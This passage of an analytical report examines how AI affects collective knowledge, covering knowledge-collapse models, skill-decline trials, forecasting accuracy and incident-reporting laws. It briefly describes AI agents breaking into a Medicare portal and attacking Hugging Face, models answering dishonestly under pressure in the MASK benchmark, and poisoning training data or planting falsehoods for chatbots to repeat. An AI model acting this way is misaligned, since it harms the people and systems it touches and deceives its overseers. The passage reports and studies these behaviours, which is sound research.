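Whether this process ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues define the elasticity of effort as ε = 1/(α − 1), so if the reward falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%. When general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to replace what goes out of date is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. If ε is 2, people cut their effort only by half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If ε is 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge declines further.

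A community with ε above 4 can therefore become trapped without knowledge. It may avoid the trap if it starts with plenty of knowledge and the AI's precision is below a threshold. Above that threshold, every such community ends up in the trap, however much it knew at the start.

The table gives an example calculated from these equations with invented numbers. A decision succeeds only if the doctor is right about both the disease and the patient. Before the AI arrives, doctors are right about the disease 84% of the time.

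| AI's precision (τ) | Right about the patient | Decision succeeds at first | Decision succeeds in the long run, ε = 2 | Decision succeeds in the long run, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 61% | 59% | 0% |

(The example uses a starting precision of 1 for knowledge about the patient and Σ² = 0.25, and assumes that a doctor's own effort adds very little to Y.)

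Early results would be misleading. At first, a more accurate AI leads to better decisions in both communities, so a trial that ended then would favor the more accurate AI. But in the community with ε = 5, that AI eventually destroys all useful knowledge. The last part of the decline in long-run knowledge comes suddenly at the threshold. Doctors would still be right about the disease half of the time just below it, but would end up knowing nothing just above it.

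The community with ε = 2 also loses some general knowledge, but the better advice makes up for it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a sufficiently accurate AI would eventually make even this kind of community worse off, although the decline would be smooth.

### Which assumptions matter

An elasticity above 4 is high. Economists usually find that individual workers' hours respond to pay with an elasticity well below 1. The comparison is loose because an hour of study is easier to skip than an hour of work, but nobody has shown that learning has an elasticity anywhere near 4. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic.

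The result also depends on people adding to general knowledge when they learn about their own case. Acemoglu and colleagues consider people who can partly separate the two. The trap would be harder to fall into if contributions to general knowledge fell by a smaller proportion than effort. For instance, if a 1% fall in effort cut contributions by only 0.5%, a stable trap would require an elasticity above 8.

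The basic model's weakest assumption is probably that AI gives advice about individual cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems have mastered Go by playing against themselves, found faster ways to multiply matrices, and proved theorems. In an extension where AI produces some general knowledge by itself, knowledge can fall to a low level but cannot collapse completely. In another extension, AI helps people pool what they learn, but more accurate AI still drives knowledge towards zero unless pooling improves fast enough to outweigh the lost effort.

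In the model, the AI also stays just as accurate after human knowledge has disappeared, but actual AI developers depend heavily on what people write and discover. If the AI's advice got worse as human knowledge declined, people would have a reason to start learning again, which might stop the decline.

The model leads to the awkward conclusion that, if the threat is real, a regulator should deliberately make AI advice less accurate. The regulator might first have to withhold the advice entirely until knowledge recovers. In communities that pool knowledge extremely well and have an elasticity above 4, the best precision for the AI is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator aiming for that precision would have to stay close to a threshold that nobody knows how to measure.

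Some evidence supports the first steps. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for help. They also cite signs that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But fewer posts may not mean less knowledge, because some of the lost questions were probably repeats and programmers can share what they learn elsewhere. Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026) adds no data but presents a separate formal theory in which unverified reasoning builds up like a debt.

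### What happens when the AI is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or on reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college admissions test. Half or slightly more of them had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and get it. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

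| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the group with AI could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. In the second trial, they used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

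How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, even though the groups scored about the same on the opening test. TIME (2026) reports a similar pattern in research on a different kind of task. When people had enough time, using AI early made their work worse, partly because they stuck to the model's first framing of the issue. Those who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views.

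The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in a ministry or an AI company. Participants earned about three dollars whether or not their answers were right, and spent 10 to 15 minutes on the task. Officials work with colleagues, face deadlines and have careers to protect. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they don't know whether the effect lasts a day, or whether it grows over months of use.

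The trials also measured the wrong skill for this question. Governments will more often need to notice mistakes by an AI they are still using than to work after losing access without warning, which will be rare. The trials did not test this well, because their chatbot was built to give correct answers. A more relevant trial would give analysts an AI for several months, insert occasional errors into its reports, and compare how many they caught with the number caught by analysts who did the work themselves.

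The best evidence about professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in their normal work at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This is a large drop, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of it.

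### Planting falsehoods for AI to repeat

When people rely on AI for answers, propagandists can also try to influence them by publishing material for AI models to pick up rather than for people to read, a practice sometimes called LLM grooming. Developers may include the material in the text they use to train a model, or a chatbot may find it when it searches the web to answer a question. In the second case, an article posted in the morning could influence an answer that afternoon.

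The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish Kremlin claims in many languages and seem to have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

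Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review later that year found a much lower rate. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, about 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers argued that the chatbots cited these sites mainly because reliable sources hadn't covered the question (a "data void"), and that there was little sign of successful grooming.

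The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard picked claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write propaganda. Its figure better reflects how chatbots respond when someone pushes them towards a falsehood, while the lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. Both figures are out of date because developers have since replaced the models.

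Planting material in training data may be easier than the size of the data suggests. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden trigger in a language model, even one more than twenty times larger than the smallest they tested. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. It would probably be harder to make a model repeat a specific lie that thousands of accurate documents contradict.

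If data voids are the real problem, questions about advanced AI are clearly vulnerable. Millions of pages discuss who won an election, but there may be very few about whether a particular Chinese laboratory has suspended a training run. A planted article could be the only one that answers the question.

The same thing can happen by accident. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes how one AI system could report news that others then absorb and spread. For example, another system might find the posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki and treat them as a human source.

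### From weaker judgement to lasting loss of control

A society can be badly informed for a long time without suffering a catastrophe. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests one way in which the damage could add up. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.
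- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be great enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals could kill more people if the public has learned to distrust every official announcement, including advice about where to go. Poor information could also prevent a government from finding out who was responsible, or lead it to retaliate against the wrong country.

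Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a machine suddenly seizing power. But he aims to show only that the scenario is plausible enough to study. He also sets aside the ways AI might reduce each harm, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks, so we can't infer from his argument how likely a catastrophe is.

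*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, explains how people might permanently lose control without a sudden disaster or an AI rebellion. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do most of the work, companies and governments can function without ordinary people and have less reason to serve their interests. Changes in one area could then speed up changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to rewrite the laws.

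In the gradual disempowerment argument, people lose power mainly because institutions no longer need them. Weaker judgement could prevent people from recognising this while they still have enough power to stop it. Liu and colleagues say that their trials provide cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. That reading is generous, because the three experiments were short and none measured how much power people had.

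The table sets out the steps from reliance on AI to a lasting loss of control, with the evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People let AI do some of their thinking | Strong: most users in one trial mainly asked for answers |
| Their own skills decline | Moderate: short randomised trials, and observational research on doctors |
| Institutions get worse at catching AI's errors | Weak: plausible, but hardly tested |
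| Institutions depend on AI so heavily that they can't reverse course | Conjecture |
| AI-run institutions act against people's interests, and people can't regain control | Conjecture |

The third step doesn't follow automatically from the second, because institutions can compensate for individual weaknesses. Airlines let computers do much of the flying, but they also make pilots practise for emergencies in simulators. A regulator could likewise require staff to assess some AI systems without help. AI could also damage institutions more directly, even when their staff are excellent. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a position paper, gives examples: floods of AI-written messages could hide what the public actually thinks, and officials could come to rely on AI decisions that nobody can audit.

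The fourth step depends on how hard it would be to stop using AI. A ministry that relied on it for every budget might need years to rebuild its own expertise, and competition with other countries could make even a short interruption look dangerous. This is reasonable speculation, but governments have abandoned expensive technologies before. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a forum post, describes a much more extreme scenario in which groups of people hand their resources to AI systems that they trust to reason for them, and their beliefs then become self-reinforcing and almost impossible to change. The post gives a clear picture of what permanent error might look like, but no evidence that it will happen.

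The last step is the hardest to judge, because people could give AI systems a lot of authority without regretting it. If the systems reliably did what people wanted, a society that had forgotten how to run its own power grid would be fragile but not necessarily oppressed. A catastrophe would also require the systems to fail or pursue the wrong goals. Weaker human judgement makes people less likely to notice such problems in time, but it doesn't make the systems' goals worse, except where developers rely on AI to check the next AI.

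### Why AI might improve collective knowledge

AI could also strengthen a society's ability to correct its errors. Forethought argues in its newsletter that AI has huge potential to help people work out what is true and make good decisions, and that feedback loops could easily make things much better or much worse. If a tool helps people recognise which tools are reliable, they will choose better tools next time, and the improvement will compound.

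Some evidence also supports the optimistic view. Acemoglu and colleagues point to AI's role in designing new proteins, and to research in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background on each problem. Chatbots can also correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

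Unaided skill may also be the wrong thing to measure. Most engineers would do worse without calculators, but nobody thinks bridges were safer before calculators. A society corrects its errors through courts, scientific journals, audits and newspapers, and AI could make all of these faster and cheaper. An AI that checked every calculation in every published paper would find many mistakes that human reviewers never had time to look for. Worse results on a test of fractions therefore don't by themselves show that a society is declining. But the comparison with calculators is less reassuring about AI in general, because AI can argue with its users and could give people across a country the same subtly wrong answer about economics.

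Market pressure may help as well. A law firm whose chatbot invents court cases will look for a better one, and a company that can prove its model is more accurate can use that to attract customers. The pressure is strongest where users soon discover errors. A programmer learns within minutes that code doesn't run, and an investor might know within a year that a forecast was wrong. Users are much worse at judging claims they can't check, and in the persuasion experiments they could barely tell true claims from false ones. They may then favor whichever chatbot is most agreeable. This problem is extreme for someone who asks whether a new AI system is safe, because a wrong answer can look good until the system fails.

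## How can the quality of an information environment be measured?

Beliefs about whether an AI system is safe are hard to test, since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Researchers have instead measured things they can check sooner, such as the accuracy of short-term forecasts and chatbots' answers, and the public's ability to spot false claims.

### Forecasts

Well-informed people should make better predictions than badly informed ones, so one way to grade a group's beliefs is to record its forecasts and wait. The usual grade is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

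Brier score = (p − o)².

Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while someone who gives it a 60% chance scores 0.16. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes predictions, notes that anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If you believe the probability is p but state q, your expected score is

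p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only if q = p, so you can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even if you are perfectly calibrated.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier contests. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The squared errors of these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84. If AI had narrowly missed the gold medal, they would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, so one event is a poor basis for judging a forecaster. But across this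 and three other AI questions, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of only 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Neither group was pessimistic about all technology, since both expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be.

The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers every month. It chose experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel is therefore a reasonable guide to what officials are likely to hear. Each question has rules for settling it, and the institute pays panelists partly according to their accuracy. Only 280 of the about 4,000 experts listed took part, though adjusting for who responded didn't change the main results.

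Some of the panel's forecasts quickly went out of date. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader commented under that post that the set had 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

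In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's median and close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year. In mathematics, 23% of the experts surveyed in 2025 expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, meaning that it would score too high for the test to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 claimed 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. If that counts as saturation, it happened more than four years before that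 date.

These forecasts are medians of a quantity, not probabilities of an event, so the Brier score doesn't apply to them directly. A better check is whether results exceed the median about half the time, as they should if the panel is well calibrated. One result above the median is therefore not a sign of poor forecasting. A long run of them would suggest bias, though less strongly than if the questions were independent, because one fast year for AI raises scores on every benchmark at once.

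Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which another group, of 421 people, made much better predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
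| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group was roughly right about most of the benchmarks but much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. It also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, with median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI raised all three, giving the forecasts Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Three questions are too few to support a firm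 conclusion, but the least accurate forecast was for weapons, the danger of most interest to a regulator, and Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people who weren't experts in biology.

Most of the 421 participants came through a newsletter and posts on X. Those who worked in AI were mostly junior, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Officials are more likely to consult eminent professors, so good forecasts of AI progress may have existed in 2025 but come from people whom governments don't consult. The two surveys used different questions in different years, so they can't show whether this is true. A fair comparison would give both groups the same questions.

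Short-term forecasting accuracy may be a poor guide to whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters can also score very well in uneventful years by predicting that nothing will change. Individual superforecasters and experts in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that did this, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

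### Delays

A second measure is how long the people who must act on an incident take to learn of it, since a correct belief is useless if it comes too late. This delay is simple to calculate. For the Medicare break-in, about twelve weeks passed before OpenAI told the agency that ran the portal. It helps to divide the delay into the time a company takes to notice the incident, the time it then takes to tell anyone, and the time the message takes to pass through a government, because different people can shorten each part.

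The average delay in discovering incidents can be misleading because it leaves out incidents that nobody discovers. Suppose a company's AI agents cause ten incidents in a year. The company finds four of them after 10 days each and misses the other six, so its average delay is 10 days. It then improves its monitoring, searches its old records, and finds four more incidents 200 days after they happened. Its average delay rises to 105 days, so judging the company by this number would penalize it for finding more of its incidents.

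The length of a delay also means little without a deadline. A week's delay may not matter if a model is still inside the laboratory, but it matters a great deal if the developer is about to publish the weights. A more useful measure would be the share of warnings that reached the right person in time to act. Calculating it would require a record of when each decision became irreversible, which public accounts of incidents often leave out.

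### AI models as sources

People increasingly ask chatbots about the world, so the accuracy of chatbots is part of any information environment. TruthfulQA, an early test from 2021, has 817 questions on subjects that people often get wrong, such as superstitions and medical myths. A model's score is the share of its answers that are true. The questions have long been public, so a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers.

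Newer tests also measure whether a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it declines to answer, so scores range from −100 to 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly but scored only 13, so it must have answered about 40% incorrectly and declined only about 7%. A model that answered only 20% correctly and declined the rest would have scored 20. That model might be a better adviser for an official who can't check the answers, because it gave no wrong ones.

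Honesty has to be measured separately from accuracy, because a model can be mistaken without lying. In the MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, researchers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it treats as true. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by telling it to protect a company's reputation, and compare the two answers. More capable models answered more accurately when asked neutrally but weren't more honest under pressure.

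Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and scores like these go out of date within months. The scores also depend heavily on which questions are asked, as the two conflicting studies of the Pravda network showed. A test for officials would need questions that officials ask, such as whether a particular laboratory has had an accident. The correct answers change every week, so the testers would have to keep updating the test.

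### Populations and countries

In the OECD's Truth Quest survey, published in 2024, about 40,000 people in 21 countries judged claims in an online game designed to resemble a social media feed. They judged 60% of the claims correctly on average, with country averages ranging from 54% in Brazil to 66% in Finland. People's confidence in their own ability had little to do with how well they did. Testing people this way is more useful than asking them whether they can spot fake news, since most would presumably say yes.

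The percentage of claims that people judge correctly doesn't show which mistakes they make. Suppose two people each judge ten true claims and ten false ones. One accepts eight of the true claims and six of the false ones. The other accepts four of the true claims and two of the false ones. Both are right 60% of the time, but the first is easy to deceive and the second might ignore a real warning. A campaign that turned the first kind of person into the second wouldn't change the country's score.

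Country indices cover institutions as well as individuals. IREX, an American education and media non-profit, publishes the Vibrant Information Barometer. Panels of local experts score each country from 0 to 40 on about twenty indicators, including the quality of the news, whether people have several sources, and whether governments use good information in their decisions. IREX averages the scores. The barometer measures things that a quiz can't, such as whether journalists can work freely.

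But the scores are judgements, and one country's panel may be harsher than another's. Averaging can also hide a weakness. A country that scored 35 for its newspapers and 5 for how its officials use evidence would average 20, the same as a country that scored 20 for both. The barometer has concentrated on Eastern Europe, the Balkans and Central Asia, so it doesn't cover the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading AI systems. Even a perfect index of the American public's knowledge would reveal little about the few hundred people who decide whether to train or release a dangerous model.

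### The harm of particular falsehoods

None of these measures does much to distinguish harmless false claims, such as a fake video of a cat, from harmful ones, such as a fake cure for cancer. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project between the fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster, is an attempt to distinguish them. It applies a model for assessing harm to 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. People saw these pieces tens of millions of times in total.

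The researchers classified the 112 items in two steps. They first asked whether each item gives people a substantially false picture or is only narrowly inaccurate, and judged that 94 give a substantially false picture. They then asked whether each of all 112 could contribute to a specific harm, either by itself or when people see similar claims repeatedly. They found that 46 had substantial potential to do so and 66 had little or none.

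The possible harms fall into eight fields:

- serious unrest or vigilante violence,
- abuse bad enough to affect someone's health or behaviour,
- financial loss through scams,
- damage to health,
- how people deal with the police and courts,
- attitudes to climate policy,
- belief in dangerous conspiracy theories, and
- wider social and political attitudes.

Full Fact also estimates who might suffer. One outcome would affect a single named person, and 39 could affect much or all of society.

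Rating items by the harm they could do is a clear improvement on counting falsehoods or views, because more than half of the items turned out to matter little. Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot and not an exhaustive sample, so the 41% figure can't be generalised to all AI-made misinformation. The ratings also don't measure the harm an item did. To find out whether a fake video contributed to a riot, researchers would have to know what the rioters had seen and whether they would have stayed at home without it.

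The eight fields suit a fact-checker deciding what to correct first, but they fit catastrophic risk less well. Suppose a false claim about the safety of a new model reaches only twelve people, all of them officials deciding whether to allow it. The claim matches none of the fields except perhaps the last, but it could do more harm than a scam that a million people see. A ninth field could cover decisions about dangerous technology, though fact-checkers would have trouble finding such claims because they can't see private briefings.

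### Surveys of perceived risk

The best-known figures about misinformation measure how much it worries people, not the quality of information. They come from an annual World Economic Forum survey that asks hundreds of experts and leaders which dangers worry them most. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, misinformation and disinformation ranked first among risks for the following two years. In 2026 they ranked second, behind economic conflict between states. That drop is not evidence that the world's information improved in 2025, because respondents had become more worried about something else.

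*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' estimates of the probability that various risks from AI will cause catastrophic harm. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. They ranked false information fifth for severity and gave it an average 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new precautions. The study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage of similar scale, such as damage to democracy.

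Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. This number is also limited to the harm that AI could do by generating or spreading falsehoods. It doesn't measure whether false beliefs about AI make other AI catastrophes more likely.

Such estimates can differ widely between expert panels. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median expert estimate of 62% for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts put the chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031 at 25%, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by that year. Yet Saeri's experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from just one category, AI systems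 with dangerous capabilities, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap could come from intangible harms, which only Saeri and colleagues counted. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Institute reported medians. Even so, a minister's impression of the danger could depend heavily on which survey they read.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other weaknesses of expert surveys, including the effects of question wording, who agrees to answer, and anchoring on a number respondents have already seen. It notes that the median date experts gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys. The experts may have learned from recent progress, or they may have been following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away.

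These surveys are still useful because a government needs to know what experts fear, if only to decide what to investigate. Opinion is also part of the information environment, since officials act on it. But if a newspaper campaign made every respondent more worried about misinformation, misinformation would rank higher while the quality of information stayed the same or fell.

### Why a good score may not mean less risk

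Grading a belief requires knowing the truth, and there is often no agreed truth about advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gets around this in one question by asking when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That question can be settled, but its answer will be another opinion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the institute reported answers to a similar question about the speed of AI progress. The institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

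The probability a panelist gives a scenario can differ a lot from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she is 70% sure that progress will be slow, and expects everyone to recognise whichever scenario happens. She will then think the most likely result is that 100% of the panel chooses "slow". If she instead thinks that experts are bad at recognising rapid progress, her answer will be different, even though her view of AI is the same. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the issue didn't affect its main findings.

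Sometimes the company whose risks people are trying to judge also determines the answer. The questions about OpenAI's danger ratings, for example, depended on ratings that OpenAI gave itself. A fourth question was whether OpenAI's persuasion rating would rise, and the median forecast was 40%. Nobody could score that forecast because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April.

People also change their behaviour once a score matters to them. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise their company's result on SWE-bench Verified. The same would happen with measures of information quality. A company judged on how fast it reports incidents could send a notice within an hour that leaves out everything useful. One judged on how often its chatbot is wrong could train it to refuse difficult questions, including those people most need help with. Testers can reduce the problem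 by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, but then outsiders have to take the results on trust.

Nobody has linked any of these measures to the probability of a catastrophe, and this is the most serious gap. The example of the regulator with two tests shows why the link isn't simple. The table gives the regulator's Brier scores, assuming that it understands its tests perfectly and that 5% of AI systems are dangerous.

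| What the regulator has | Brier score | Disasters if it halts systems above 10% | Disasters if it halts systems above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.0475 | 5% | 5% |
| Degraded test | 0.0471 | 5% | 5% |
| Good test | 0.0355 | 0.5% | 5% |

The good test improves the Brier score by a quarter. It prevents nine-tenths of disasters under one regulator and none under the other, whose competitors have persuaded it to accept more risk. If 5% of systems are dangerous, a regulator who always estimated zero danger would score 0.05, only slightly worse than one who always estimated 5%. But a cautious regulator who halts any system with more than a 1% chance of danger would stop every system if it believed the 5% estimate and none if it believed the estimate of zero. The two estimates get similar Brier scores because the score doesn't account for how much harm an error causes.

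Researchers can't easily work backwards from AI catastrophes either, because there have been none to compare. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to give very broad ranges. A model's capabilities are easier to test, but they call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk. Information quality is a less direct proxy still, because its effect also depends on what people would do with the information.

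### What a measure for AI decisions would need

A measure aimed at AI decisions could check how well informed the people who make them are. For example, an outside laboratory might be about to test whether a new model can seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Beforehand, a neutral body could privately ask the responsible government official and the developer's safety staff how likely they think it is that the model can. If the staff say 60%, the official says 10%, and the model turns out to be dangerous, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.81. The gap of 0.65 suggests that the staff had useful knowledge that never reached the government. If both had said 10%, neither saw the danger as likely, and the remedy would be better research rather than more disclosure.

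The official should also state in advance the probability above which they would halt the model. The staff's estimate would have changed the decision if that threshold were 30%, but not if it were 80%. Counting such cases over time would show how often better information could have changed a decision, which none of the existing measures does.

Governments could use drills to measure delays. A regulator could ask a company to send a realistic but harmless warning, marked as a drill for those who need to know, and time how long it takes to reach someone with authority. Because the regulator would know how many warnings the company had sent, it could also count how many got lost. If it mixed in some false reports, it could check whether officials were getting better at telling them from the realistic warnings or just reacting to every report.

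This design has its own problems. It would treat the laboratory's finding as the truth, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain such findings can be. A company's lawyers might not let its staff put a 60% chance of danger in writing. Major decisions are also rare. With a dozen a year, one surprise like the one in the example would change the official's average score by about 0.05, so it could take years to tell whether anything had improved. A government might also want to keep the results secret, because they would show its rivals what it didn't know.

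## What could improve the information, and does it work?

If a company's safety staff know that a model is dangerous and the responsible official doesn't, the official has to find out in time. A law can require the company to report the danger, or outsiders can inspect the company. Rival governments need other arrangements because neither can freely inspect the other's laboratories. Voters mostly need help judging claims that already reach them.

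### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

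OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency, so a 72-hour limit could have shortened that delay by nearly four weeks. But the report would have gone to officials in New York, not Australia, and the break-in might not have counted as an incident. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or the start of a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify on that basis, though this is open to dispute, and an agent that copies unpublished statistics probably wouldn't.

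Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how well California's system works, because the emergency office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Meanwhile, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

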